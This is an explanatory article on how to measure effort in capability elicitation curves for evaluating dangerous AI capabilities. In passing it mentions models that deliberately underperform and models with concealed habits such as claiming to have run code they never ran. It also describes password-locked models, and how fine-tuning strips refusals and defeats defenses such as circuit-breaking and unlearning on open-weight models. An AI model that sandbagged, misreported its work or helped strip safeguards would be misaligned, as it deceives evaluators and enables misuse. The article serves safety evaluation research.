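# Choosing the effort axis for capability elicitation curves: examples, steps, compute, money or expert hours

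## What is a capability elicitation curve, and what does its horizontal axis decide?

A capability elicitation curve plots how well an AI model performs a task against the effort people have put into bringing that performance out. The vertical axis is a test score, and the horizontal axis is effort, which researchers measure in training examples, training steps, arithmetic operations, dollars or hours of skilled work. The curves matter most for dangerous tasks, such as troubleshooting work with pathogens or breaking into computer networks, where a developer wants to know how hard it would be to make a given model harmful.

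The models here are mostly language models. A developer trains one on a very large body of text, which sets the values of its weights, the billions of numbers inside it. The trained model can often do more than it shows at first. Better prompts, access to tools such as a web browser, and fine-tuning (further training on a much smaller and narrower set of material) can all raise its score on a particular task. Elicitation is the name for all of this work. Evaluators who skip it may significantly underestimate what a skilled or malicious user could get out of the model, according to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body.

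### Why developers make their own models more dangerous

The case is clearest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. After release, the developer can no longer enforce its safety controls, and anyone can customize the model for good or bad ends, as the molecular biologist Steph Guerra points out in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026). Guerra's team tested a few open-weight models and found it fairly trivial, and cheap, to remove their safeguards. The developer also can't take the weights back, as Thinking Machines Lab stresses in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). When the company assessed its open-weight Inkling models, it ran a fine-tuning study to elicit worst-case capabilities. A developer that tests only the version it is about to publish, with its refusals intact, doesn't measure what others could make the model do.

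OpenAI did the same exercise with gpt-oss, an open-weight model from 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained it further to do as well as possible at biology and at hacking challenges. They assumed an adversary who had strong machine-learning skills, could collect specialist data and had perhaps a seven-figure dollar budget for computing time, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. On OpenAI's own tests, the altered model scored overall below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to fall short of its "High" danger level. This finding contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

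Regulators have started to ask for this kind of work, including for closed models. Companies that sign the European Union's general-purpose AI code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), commit to eliciting capabilities at least as well as the misuse actors relevant to each risk scenario could. The code lists fine-tuning as one method.

The reasoning behind such tests is usually an inability argument: the model is safe to release because it is too weak to cause the harm in question, even if somebody removes every restriction on it. *Safety Cases* (2024), a catalogue of arguments developers could put to regulators, breaks this one into steps. A red team, people who play the attacker, lists ways the model might help cause a disaster. Since nobody should test directly whether a model can help develop a bioweapon, the team designs safe proxy tasks, such as a set of related questions on which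 the model would have to score above 50 percent. The developer fine-tunes the model to do these tasks and finds that it still fails. The argument also depends on some premises that are harder to check: that fine-tuning brings out whatever ability is there, that the model stays incapable as people modify it after release, and that the red team is about as resourceful as real attackers.

Fine-tuning matters so much because a success is stronger evidence about a model's capability than a failure. One success shows that the model can do something, but a failure may only mean that nobody used the right prompt or that the model deliberately underperformed.

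But no developer can show that a model would still fail however much it was fine-tuned, and the claim would be false for almost any model, since somebody with enough data and computing power could in effect train a new one. The claim therefore needs a budget, as in "with effort up to B, the score stays below T", where T is the score at which the developer would start to worry. An elicitation curve is the natural evidence for such a claim. The developer marks B on the horizontal axis and T on the vertical axis, and checks that the curve is still below T at B. The gap between the curve and T at that point is a margin of safety.

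A single score before fine-tuning cannot reliably distinguish a latent capability from an absent one, because the two can look identical at that point, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. A latent capability may need very little data and computing power to surface, which puts it within reach of people with few resources, whereas an absent one has to be taught. *Bits That Count* reports extreme cases in which a single training example unlocked much of the performance a model could reach.

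A single score after fine-tuning can mislead as well. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compared models that had a concealed bad habit, such as flattering the user's mistakes, with models that did not. Neither kind of model learned the habit when training could change too few of the weights, and both learned it when training could change too many, so the difference showed up only in between. Dangerous skills may behave differently from hidden habits, but an evaluator who looks at only one level of effort runs the same risk.

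### The units of a training run

An example is a training input paired with the answer the trainer wants, such as a question and its correct solution. Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. One example might be 50 tokens long and another 5,000.

Trainers use such material in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model examples and adjust its weights to make the wanted answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, they give the model tasks, score its attempts, and strengthen the behavior that earned high scores. *Safety Cases* treated supervised fine-tuning as the gold standard for inability arguments because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior the model happens to try, so its failure is weaker evidence of inability. A year later, Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning and found that supervised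 fine-tuning added little on their hacking tasks.

Trainers rarely feed in examples one at a time. They group them into batches, and each batch produces one update of the weights, which is an optimizer step. In the notation of Donoway and colleagues, adapted to batches, step *j* is

θⱼ = A(θⱼ₋₁, Bⱼ)

where θⱼ₋₁ stands for the weights before the step, Bⱼ for the batch and θⱼ for the weights afterwards. The training algorithm A includes every setting that affects the update, such as the learning rate, which governs how far one step moves the weights. One full pass through the examples is an epoch. A recipe is the whole package: the data, the algorithm with its settings, and the number of passes.

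Compute is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Trainers can reduce the compute they need with low-rank adapters (LoRA). They freeze the original weights, train two thin matrices alongside a large weight matrix, and add the product of the two to it. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while its rank-16 adapters hold about 131,000, or less than 1 percent as many. Some researchers measure effort by the number of parameters (individual weights) trained. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports recovering up to half of a performance gap by training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters.

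A simple identity ties several of these quantities together:

steps × batch size = examples × epochs = example presentations

An example presentation is one showing of one example to the model, and repeats count. The number of presentations equals the number of steps times the batch size if the batches divide the examples evenly; otherwise, the last batch of each pass is smaller and the total is slightly lower. In one experiment, Kane and colleagues used 200 examples and a batch size of 8, so their default run of 100 steps makes 800 presentations and shows the model each example four times. They measured the score every five steps, so a single run can supply a whole curve.

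By the same identity, those 800 presentations could also have been 800 different examples shown once each or 8 examples shown a hundred times each, and a person would need very different amounts of time to write the two sets. In reinforcement learning, each presentation shows the model a task, such as one of the 264 hacking challenges in the gpt-oss study. The model may write several long attempts at the task, so one presentation can take far more compute than in supervised fine-tuning.

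### Two recipes and a reversal

Suppose two recipes bring the same model to the same worrying score. Recipe A uses 100 examples that experts wrote by hand, spending one hour on each, and trains the model on each example 10 times. Recipe B uses 10,000 examples that another AI model generated, trains on each example once, and took a specialist 5 hours to set up. Both recipes use batches of 10, and all the examples are the same length.

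| Unit of effort | Recipe A | Recipe B | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 100 | 10,000 | A |
| Example presentations | 1,000 | 10,000 | A |
| Optimizer steps | 100 | 1,000 | A |
| FLOPs of training (A = 1) | 1 | 10 | A |
| Expert hours | 100 | 5 | B |
| Labor at $100 an hour | $10,000 | $500 | B |

A is better on every computational measure, but B takes less human time. Which is cheaper overall depends on the cost of computing. B saves $9,500 in labor, but its user must pay for ten times as much training and for generating the examples. If generation were free, B would be cheaper as long as A's training run cost less than about $1,050, which is likely for a small run but might not hold for a very large model.

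Now suppose that only recipe A exists, and the evaluator draws its curve by growing the dataset while keeping the 10 passes and the batch size fixed. Fifty examples take 50 hours and 50 steps; 200 examples take 200 hours and 200 steps. Redrawing the curve in hours changes the labels on the axis and nothing else. With recipe B the change is more violent, because the 5 hours of setup are the same for 1,000 examples as for 10,000. A curve that climbs gently over 1,000 steps turns into a wall at the five-hour mark. Even so, no point that took more steps ends up to the left of one that took fewer. Within one recipe a change of axis stretches or squashes the curve, and a developer who converts the budget along with the axis reaches the same verdict about the model. (The squashed version is less informative, of course.)

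When both recipes are plotted together, A's curve reaches the worrying score first if the horizontal axis is steps, but B's gets there first if the axis is expert hours.

This matters because an inability argument is about the best score that anyone could reach within the budget, by whatever recipe. If cost(r) is what recipe r costs in the chosen unit, the quantity of interest is

S(B) = the highest score of any recipe r with cost(r) ≤ B

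and the unit decides which recipes count as affordable. Imagine a developer who sets the limit at 1,000 examples and tests only recipe B. The test stops with a tenth of B's data, the score is still low, and the model passes, although recipe A would have got there with 100 examples. A developer who sets the limit at 50 expert hours and tests only recipe A makes the opposite mistake: A is half finished when the hours run out, while B needed five. Both developers have drawn an accurate curve of the recipe they tried. The error is to read it as S(B).

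Studies do not always state the curve and the budget in the same unit. Wallace and colleagues plotted one of their biology scores against the number of reinforcement-learning steps, but described their adversary in terms of dollars, skills and access to data. Relating the two requires a conversion, and a count of steps leaves out some of the effort. For example, they note that assembling some of their datasets probably took more expertise than a novice would have.

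Company policies can be even vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers one framework in which the developer promised to extrapolate its elicitation resources to those of the relevant threat actors. The assessors gave it 75 percent on that criterion and asked for more detail on what those resources were and how much compute went into fine-tuning. Without such figures, an outsider cannot tell where on the horizontal axis the developer stopped.

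### Effort spent and capability gained

The vertical axis needs as much care as the horizontal one, and the two are easy to confuse. A large effort can raise scores very little. In the gpt-oss study, the hacking training raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and the model still solved none of the simulated networks without hints. The biology training helped much more. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the further training took it past the human expert baseline. Wallace and colleagues attribute the biology gains partly to the end of the refusals and partly to greater skill, so the height of such a curve reflects both willingness and ability.

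Researchers also rescale the vertical axis. Kane and colleagues divided each score by the score the same model reached when training could change all of the adapter's weights. When training could change only 5 percent of those weights, one model reached 0.64 of its full score for a habit it was known to have (claiming to have run code it had not run) and 0.00 for two habits it was not known to have. The 0.64 is a result that could not be calculated from the 5 percent limit on training.

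Gain is easiest to mistake for effort when it is measured in compute. AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved models about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. This figure, which researchers call the compute-equivalent gain, measures how much better the models became, so it belongs on the vertical axis. The techniques themselves may have used a tiny fraction of the compute that went into the original training.

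## What does the number of training examples measure?

The simplest unit for the horizontal axis is the number of examples in the fine-tuning set. Examples are easy to count, and the count doesn't depend on the hardware or the model's size. It is also a proxy for how much information about the task the model lacked, which evaluators want to know. A model that reaches a worrying score after four examples probably had most of the skill already, while one that needs forty thousand had to get much more of it from the data.

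An attacker may also be short of data. Anyone with money can rent computing time, but correct worked answers to laboratory problems have to come from someone who knows the subject or a model that can solve the problems. If a developer believes that the relevant attackers could collect at most a few hundred good examples, it can read the capability they could elicit directly from a curve plotted against the number of examples.

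Some tasks need only one example and others need a few hundred, even when the model has the skill from the start. This conflicts with the assumption in both arguments that one example is worth about as much as another.

### Capabilities behind a password

To find out how many examples it takes to bring out a hidden capability, researchers need a model that they know has one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, each model imitated a weaker one, usually with about 1 billion parameters. The default password was an innocuous sentence that described the problem as special, placed at both ends of the prompt. Most of the prompts that called for weak answers contained a different sentence in its place,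 so the model had to learn the particular password rather than react to any odd remark.

The team then tried to recover the capability by fine-tuning, as an auditor who didn't know the password would have to. The model's score with the password showed what it could do, so the team could compare every attempt with a known ceiling, which evaluators of ordinary models don't have.

The four main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining what is wrong with a faulty program, and answering MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. For code and mathematics, the demonstrations came from GPT-4, which was much stronger than the locked models. On the tasks that require long written answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were little better than 4. MMLU, however, took a few hundred demonstrations.

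The demonstrations did not have to cover the whole task. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the model on mathematics problems from one category or one difficulty level, its performance recovered on the others as well, even when each category had its own password. On MMLU, the transfer was usually good but depended on the subject.

The locks used in 2024 to hide a model's abilities were fairly easy to bypass. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) made a more robust lock using a method based on circuit-breaking, a form of safety training that disrupts the internal activity behind unwanted outputs. Clever prompts still recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on code generation.

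Four examples may not be enough in other cases, because the locked models had just been trained in the skill that the lock concealed, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. A small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues supports this worry. They trained tiny models on a toy task, and those that had learned the lock from the beginning needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that acquired it later through fine-tuning. That is still not much data, but the task was applying simple functions to short strings of digits, which is very different from troubleshooting an experiment.

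### What the count leaves out

The same study also shows that a count of examples can be badly misleading. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked model's score rose above Llama-7B's own but generally stayed well below the ceiling, however many demonstrations it got. An evaluator with only those demonstrations would see the curve level off and might conclude that the model had reached its full capability. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous biological and hacking skills by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues argued that their result weakened the conclusions one could draw from such a test.

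Correct demonstrations are not always good enough either. On the task of explaining faulty programs, training on a few reference explanations raised the score, but it then plateaued well below the ceiling. This is probably because the hidden skill came from reinforcement learning, which had improved the model more than imitating the reference explanations could. Training on explanations written by the strong version of the model itself brought the score very close to the ceiling. The quality of an example therefore depends partly on the model that learns from it, and a correct answer in a form the model can't easily reproduce may be less useful than one it could have written itself.

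The number of examples also doesn't reflect their length. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU needed more examples because each answer is a single choice, whereas a whole program or proof is more informative and harder to memorize. The count also leaves out the labor that went into each example and the number of training passes, although many passes worked best in their experiments.

In reinforcement learning, it isn't clear what to count. In expert iteration, one of the study's methods, the locked model wrote 640 candidate solutions in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64. This recovered most of its hidden ability to write code. Nobody supplied a correct solution, so the number of demonstrations was zero, but the model trained on 3,200 solutions and the team had to check 32,000. The method also depended on the locked model producing some good solutions by chance at the start.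 In mathematics, its initial answers were almost never right, so there was little good work to reinforce and the results were worse.

The number of examples is still useful, but a statement like "the score stays below T with up to 500 examples" is not very informative unless the developer also reports who or what wrote the examples, how long they were, and how many times the model saw each one.

### Rationing parameters

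Another approach is to limit how much training can change the model, while keeping the number of examples the same. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, an earlier paper with Donoway as first author, did this by training only a small, random subset of the model's parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 percent. A logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S, fits the relation between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap closed.

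If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 trained parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, which is less than the text of this paragraph. The training set may have been much larger, but the change to the model has to fit into those 200 bytes. Nearly everything else the model needed for the task must have been in the model before training.

The number of parameters trained is an upper bound on the number elicitation requires, and better methods can lower it. One way is to choose the parameters more carefully than at random. *FISH-Tuning* (2025) chose them by Fisher information, which measures how strongly each parameter affects the model's predictions. As the share of trainable parameters shrank, scores on grade-school mathematics fell sharply with random selection but hardly at all with selection by Fisher information. The bound also depends on the training method. *Learning to Reason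 in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports that updates of under a kilobyte often perform nearly as well as full fine-tuning, but only for large models trained with reinforcement learning.

The number of trainable parameters is a poor measure of an attacker's effort, though, because someone who has downloaded a model can train all of them, and training only a few may take more skill. It is more useful for diagnosing habits a model already has. Kane and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 27B, a model known to express distress in long conversations. The model learned that habit about as fully when training could change only 5 percent of an adapter's weights as when it could change all of them. It needed at least 25 percent to learn to answer English questions in Greek or to fill its answers with references to birds. The method has not been reliable for every habit, however. Another of their models had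 a concealed tendency to leave tasks unfinished, yet it struggled to relearn that tendency when training could change only 5 percent of its weights.

### Counting in bits

Examples, parameters and prompts all carry information, so it is natural to want a single scale for them. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose the length of a computer program. Let θ stand for the model's weights and δ for a target score. The complexity of the task is then

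C(δ | θ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ when it has access to θ

C is the smallest budget, in bits, that reaches a given score, which makes it the inverse of S(B). The program may contain a prompt, training data with instructions for fine-tuning, or a finished adapter. Standard software libraries don't count toward the program's length.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the three models in the study originally scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest of them, OLMo 3 32B, to 72.2 percent. For OLMo 3 7B, Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that prompts scored best at the shortest program lengths, fine-tuning on a subset of the data at middle lengths, and stored adapters at the longest. A curve plotted against the number of training examples therefore covers only the middle of the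 range of program lengths an attacker could try.

A developer's own training can greatly shorten the program. Before post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, OLMo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made almost no difference. Part of the drop may have occurred because the post-training data included GSM8K's own training problems, but one would expect post-training to shorten the program. This could be a problem for open-weight releases, because making a model more helpful may also shorten the programs needed to reach its remaining abilities.

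No algorithm can compute C exactly, so all these figures are upper bounds, and someone may later find a shorter program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also count only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. A 500-byte adapter might take weeks of skilled experimentation to find, after which anybody could copy it instantly. Program length is therefore a good measure of how much information the model needs to reach a capability, but a weaker measure of how much effort the first person to reach it will need.

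### Excess description length

The fine-tuning programs in that study use the model itself to compress their training data. An answer the model would have given anyway takes almost no space, while a surprising one takes a lot. Donoway and colleagues use the same principle to define a measure of learning called excess description length (EDL).

It starts from the loss, which is the penalty a model pays on each answer. If the model gives the correct answer a probability *p*, the loss in bits is −log₂ *p*. A model guessing among four options gives the right one a probability of 1/4 and pays 2 bits. At a probability of 1/2 it pays 1 bit, and near certainty it pays almost nothing. The trainer records the loss on each example just before the model trains on it for the first time, and adds these up. After training has finished, the trainer measures the average loss on fresh examples. With *n* training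 examples,

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i* before the model has trained on it, and L is the final test loss.

Suppose two people have identical copies of the original model and the same training software, but only one has the answers to the training questions. The sum is the number of bits that this person would have to send for the other to produce an identical trained model. The second term is the number of bits that would still be needed to send *n* new answers after training. The difference is the part of the message that the model has learned and can use on new questions.

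In an invented example, two models start out guessing on a four-option test. One already has the skill, and its losses on the first ten examples are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.2 bits, then 0.1 bits on each of the remaining seven. The other has to learn the skill, and its losses on the same examples are 2.0, 2.0, 1.9, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6 bits.

| Run | Sum of losses | Final test loss | EDL | EDL per example |
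|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent skill, 5 examples | 2.9 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.48 |
| Latent skill, 10 examples | 3.4 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.24 |
| New skill, 5 examples | 9.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.22 |
| New skill, 10 examples | 15.5 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 1.05 |

In the first row, for instance, EDL is 2.9 − 5 × 0.1 = 2.4 bits. The second batch of five examples adds nothing to the model with the latent skill, so its EDL per example halves. For the other model, the second batch is worth far more than the first, and EDL per example rises almost fivefold. (A real model would usually need many more than ten examples to learn something new.)

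EDL avoids some of the faults of a plain count. If a dataset's answers are random, the model's loss is 2 bits on every example and still 2 bits on every test question, so a thousand such examples have an EDL of zero. EDL also accounts for the length of examples. Three hundred MMLU answers hold about 600 bits for a model that is guessing, and one 600-token program holds as much if the average loss is 1 bit per token. The comparison is loose because many of the program's bits concern style and variable names, but it helps explain why a handful of programs could do what took a few hundred multiple-choice answers.

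### Latent skills, new skills and the example budget

Donoway and colleagues call the first pattern elicitation and the second teaching. In elicitation, the examples mostly show the model which of its existing abilities to use. A model that sees "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example is enough to show which kind of reply the trainer wants. Further examples are largely redundant. EDL per example falls steadily as the dataset grows, and total EDL is small compared with the improvement in the score.

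In teaching, the model has to acquire the pieces of the skill one after another. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with the coupon collector's problem from probability theory. A skill consists of *K* separate pieces, each example shows one piece at random, and one showing is enough to learn it. After *n* examples, the model knows a share of roughly 1 − e^(−n/K) of the pieces. If Δ is the loss that it saves on a question once it knows the relevant piece, then

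EDL per example ≈ (Δ/u) × [1 − (1 + u)e^(−u)], where u = n/K

For small datasets this grows in proportion to *n*. Each early example adds little because the model still fails on most new questions, but it makes the other examples more useful. The value of each additional example peaks at about 1.79 × *K* examples, when the model knows about 83 percent of the pieces, then falls because most examples repeat something the model already knows.

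What a developer can infer from a data budget depends on which of the two patterns applies. If the model has to learn a skill with 1,000 pieces, the formula above implies that an attacker with 100 examples would teach it about 10 percent of them, one with 1,000 examples about 63 percent, and one with 3,000 about 95 percent. The number of examples then predicts the result quite well, and limiting the attacker's data limits the harm. If the skill is latent, the number of examples predicts almost nothing. In the password experiments, an attacker with 4 good demonstrations of code did about as well as one with 512, and both did better than an attacker with any number of poor ones, so only a limit of about zero would have protected those models.

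How much of a skill the examples need to cover also depends on whether the skill is new or latent. If a skill is new and its parts are unrelated, examples of one part improve only that part. Learning a rule that saves 1 bit per question, but applies to only 5 percent of questions, lowers the average loss by 0.05 bits. If the skill is latent, a narrow set of examples may elicit all of it, as the mathematics problems from a single category did. An attacker who can find good examples only for the harmless parts of a subject might therefore fail if the skill is new but succeed if it is latent.

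The developer doesn't know in advance which case applies, but the curve can help to find out if it starts early enough. In a series of runs with 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on examples up to the budget, a latent skill would appear as a jump at the far left. A curve whose first point is at 1,000 examples would not show the jump. However, many tasks also require a particular format. A model quickly learns to begin with "The answer is", and the early gain this produces looks like elicitation even if the skill is absent. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

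Real tasks will often mix elicitation with gains in skill. In the gpt-oss study, removing the model's refusals was fairly pure elicitation, but the model's biology skills also improved. The number of training examples could be a good guide to the gain in skill but useless for the refusals.

### What the theory proves and what experiments have found

The proofs about EDL cover only part of the account above. Donoway and colleagues prove that expected EDL is never negative if the training and test examples are independent draws from the same source and no training step raises the expected loss on that source. Under the same conditions, EDL per example equals the average loss during training minus the final loss. They also prove that EDL per example approaches an older measure, surplus description length, as the dataset grows, if the training method eventually finds the best model available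 to it.

The rise and fall of EDL per example has been proved only for the toy models, whose learning rules Donoway and colleagues chose because they are easy to analyze. There is no proof that a language model learning virology will behave like the coupon-collector model.

The team reports both patterns in experiments with Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and a model called TinyStories-1B on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. In the most persuasive experiment, the researchers first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication in another notation. A task that had looked like teaching then began to look like elicitation, and the information it required fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is much better evidence than a correlation because the researchers created the prior knowledge themselves. *Bits That Count* extends the finding to reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following.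 None of these is a dangerous task, and most are far easier to score than skilled laboratory work.

For reasons nobody has explained, small adapters in these experiments also begin to do worse than full fine-tuning once EDL passes a certain number of bits per trainable parameter. The threshold is about 1 bit or more in teaching, but only 0.01 to 0.1 in elicitation. The teaching figure is close to what parameters seem able to hold. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) put the capacity of language models at 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. In *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured a couple of bits per trainable parameter in adapters, and found that the position of the parameters mattered more than their number. Adapters plausibly fall short in teaching because they run out of capacity, although these two studies measured stored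 or memorized information, while EDL measures only what carries over to new questions. In elicitation, adapters fall short well before they reach that capacity, and Donoway and colleagues leave the reason open.

The most serious limit of EDL as a unit of effort is that it depends on the training algorithm. In the invented example, suppose a trainer uses a lower learning rate on the model with the latent skill. Its losses on the first five examples are now 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3, and further passes over the same examples bring the test loss down to the same 0.1. EDL is now 5.4 − 0.5 = 4.9 bits instead of 2.4. The examples and the final score are identical, but the model appears to have absorbed about twice as much information. Comparing models by EDL therefore makes sense only if the algorithm stays fixed, but attackers can choose their own.

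The measure is also least reliable with few training examples, which is where a latent capability would show up. The random error in EDL per example shrinks only with the square root of *n*, so a figure based on four examples is very noisy, and an evaluator would have to repeat the run with different draws. Training for many passes on a handful of examples worked best on the password-locked models, but a step in such a run might raise the loss on new questions, which would violate the condition the proofs depend on.

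Finally, the theory covers only supervised fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues say that extending EDL to reinforcement learning will take further work, so no one can yet restate the gpt-oss study's reinforcement-learning curves in these bits.

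## What does the number of optimizer steps measure?

Research on tamper resistance, meaning how much modification it takes to break a model's safeguards or supply its missing knowledge, usually counts effort in optimizer steps, mostly for practical reasons. Training software already numbers every step and logs the loss beside it, so recording effort this way takes no extra work. A single run also produces a whole smooth curve, whereas a curve over dataset size needs a new run for each point. Steps have also become part of how the problem is defined. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, describe the field's aim as increasing the number of steps someone would need to fine-tune a model for harm.

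But steps vary greatly in size. In the tests compared below, batch sizes range from 1 to 128 examples, and example length, learning rate and model size vary too.

Some changes to a model involve no training steps. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists pruning (deleting some of the weights), quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) and merging models among the changes that can weaken safeguards. If effort is measured in optimizer steps, merging two downloaded models is plotted at zero, however capable the merged model is.

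### Models that never read the papers

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that had never seen weapons-related material would be hard to make dangerous. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they first removed biology documents that could bear on weapons. A keyword search flagged any document containing two or more terms from a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on such topics. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. In the milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents for the last stage of training and let the harmless ones through. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the training compute, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on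 general tests.

The team measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice exam on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on this exam, so the team dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly without seeing the question. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43 percent and the filtered ones scored 34 or 35 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

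O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 documents. They trained for 10,000 steps with a batch size of 16, which makes 160,000 example presentations, or 80,000 examples shown twice. Each example could hold up to 2,048 tokens, so the run could have covered at most about 328 million tokens, just above the team's total of 305 million. That total must include both passes, since a single pass would need about 3,800 tokens per example, well over the limit. The "300M tokens" in the paper's abstract are therefore about 150 million tokens of text used twice.

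The team estimated that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best defenses added after pretraining. The main comparison was with circuit-breaking, the method that also made the stronger password locks. The difference was largest when the team fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores on the biology exam did not change, but circuit-breaking quickly stopped working even though the training data contained nothing about pathogens, so an attacker could defeat it without specialist data.

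Filtering was a much weaker defense when the prompt contained the relevant information. The team used Claude to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Adding circuit-breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and access to the abstract together. Giving a model a paper to read takes no optimizer steps, so a curve plotted against fine-tuning steps can't show this weakness.

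Filtering also seems to protect only against knowledge, not willingness. O'Brien and colleagues tested smaller models that another group had trained without toxic and harmful text, and found that they resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than unfiltered ones. Even for knowledge, the details of the filtering may matter, since Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI found its own version ineffective on gpt-oss.

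O'Brien and colleagues don't claim much for their headline figure of 10,000 steps, because anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. Casper and colleagues estimate the total at perhaps tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to get. If so, the 80,000 examples describe the obstacle better than the 10,000 steps.

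### Earlier tests, ranked twice

To compare their test with previous work, O'Brien et al. tabulated ten studies that fine-tuned models of at least a billion parameters to bring out dual-use biology knowledge. Four of them (Fan et al., Hu et al., Sheshadri et al. and Che et al.) used 20 steps or fewer. The other six (Łucki et al., Qian et al., Muhamed et al., Tamirisa et al., Qi et al., and Deeb and Roger) used hundreds or thousands. Multiplying the number of steps by the batch size gives the number of example presentations.

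| Study | Most steps | Largest batch | Presentations, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | 16 | 160,000 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Deeb and Roger | 1,570 | 4 | 6,280 |
| Qian and colleagues | 1,470 | 4 | 5,880 |
| Qi and colleagues | 1,000 | 64 | 64,000 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 500 | 128 | 64,000 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | 398 | 32 | 12,736 |

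Łucki and colleagues ran three times as many steps as Qi and colleagues, but Qi and colleagues showed their models up to 21 times as many examples. The Łucki test has the most steps of the earlier tests but the fewest example presentations of the six. The order also reverses among the very short runs. Sheshadri and colleagues' 20 steps at a batch size of 2 make 40 presentations, while Che and colleagues' 16 steps at a batch size of 64 make 1,024.

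The last column is an upper bound, because O'Brien and colleagues recorded each study's largest value for each setting, and the longest run may not have used the largest batch. Presentations are also an inexact measure of training, because averaging over 64 examples makes an update more reliable but doesn't usually move the model 64 times as far.

How much longer the *Deep Ignorance* test is than the earlier ones also depends on the unit. It is 3.3 times as long as the longest of them in steps, at least 2.5 times in presentations, and only about 1.5 times in distinct examples, because Tamirisa and colleagues had used 54,258. The table records how long researchers kept training, and some of them, including Qi and colleagues, trained much longer than they needed to, so these ratios don't measure how long a defense held.

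### The same defense at different learning rates

The learning rate can change the number of steps as much as the defense does. Rosati and colleagues counted the steps needed to bring publicly released models that were supposed to have lost their knowledge of dangerous biology above 60 percent on WMDP-Bio. They trained each model on 1,020 of the exam's questions in batches of 6, tested it on another 255, and stopped after 510 steps, or three passes through the training questions. They repeated this at five learning rates, four of which appear below. RMU makes a trained model unlearn a subject, and TAR, by Tamirisa and colleagues, trains a model against simulated attackers.

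| Model | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.000005 | Rate 0.00001 | Rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no defense | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Llama with RMU | over 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| Llama with TAR | over 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| *Deep Ignorance*, strict filter | not run | not run | over 510 | 126 |

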